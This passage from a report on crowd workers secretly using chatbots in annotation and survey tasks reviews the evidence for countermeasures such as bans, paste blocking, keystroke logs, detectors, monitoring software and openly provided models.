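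None of these studies measures correcting separately, but it seems very vulnerable to chatbot use. The worker already has a text to paste into a chatbot. The corrected version should sound like a model either way, because a model wrote the draft, so its style can't show whether the worker used one. A log of the edits would help more. Small changes spread over several minutes suggest that a person was reading, unlike a whole new version pasted in at once, though a patient worker could still create that pattern by retyping a chatbot's corrections.

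### What the countermeasures achieve

The simplest measure is to ask people not to use models. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this on 720 Prolific workers, both alone and combined with either showing the abstract to be summarized as an image or blocking copy and paste. Estimated use was 28% with no restrictions, 24% after a direct request, and 16% when the request was combined with either obstacle. Merely asking people to write summaries in their own words had no clear effect.

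These measures have drawbacks. The direct request reduced the retention of essential keywords by 6.2%, even in summaries that looked human. Summaries that looked synthetic kept more of those keywords but were also more alike. A ban therefore makes sense when a project needs human variety or judgment, but may make the data worse if the project only needs good summaries. Blocking paste also removes one of the best signs of model use.

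When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 28% of participants still used a model. Useless responses, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy, also became a problem and made up 29% of the total. The keystroke record was missing from 14% of responses, so some people had probably disabled the logging.

A detector can be useful for estimating how many answers come from a model but still be a poor reason to dismiss a worker, because more of its flags are wrong when model-written answers are rare. Suppose a detector catches 97% of model-written answers and wrongly flags 3% of human ones. If 30% of 10,000 answers come from a model, it flags 2,910 of them and 210 human answers, so about 7% of its flags are wrong. If only 1% come from a model, it flags 97 of them and 297 human answers, so about three-quarters of its flags are wrong.

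Because a few workers account for most AI assistance, Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers on warning signs combined from many studies, rather than judging single answers. Removing the top 5% of users would have cut the rate of assistance from 1% to 0.4%. But the researchers identified these people from chat histories, which a platform doesn't have, so it would need another way to spot them in advance. Mercor requires some contractors to install monitoring software, which is more intrusive and can't detect the use of a second device. Researchers on a smaller project can work with a few people they know and check their answers regularly, as one researcher in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey prefers to do.

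### Help in the open

Project organizers can also give workers a model openly. They then know which model the workers used and what it suggested for each item, and they can have a second group work without it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* measured anchoring this way. When workers secretly use a chatbot, the organizers don't know which answers to compare, and the chatbot may even be the model whose output the workers are supposed to judge.

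Many researchers accept some open use of models by crowd workers. Of the 120 researchers Velutharambath and colleagues asked, 51% thought it partly acceptable, most often for polishing language, and ten mentioned having people check a model's drafts. 12% would never allow it. Romberg and colleagues are developing a survey panel in which a model answers some questions for participants, who can check its answers. Of the Prolific users they asked, 69% said they would probably join, compared with 83% for an ordinary panel.

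Asking workers whether they used a model is less dependable. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment, only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of model use admitted it. Xu and Malkin promised that the answer wouldn't affect anyone's pay, but nobody on Prolific admitted using a model, even though copying and pasting showed that some had. Requesters can instead build an approved model into the task and log its use, but workers can still consult another chatbot without saying so.
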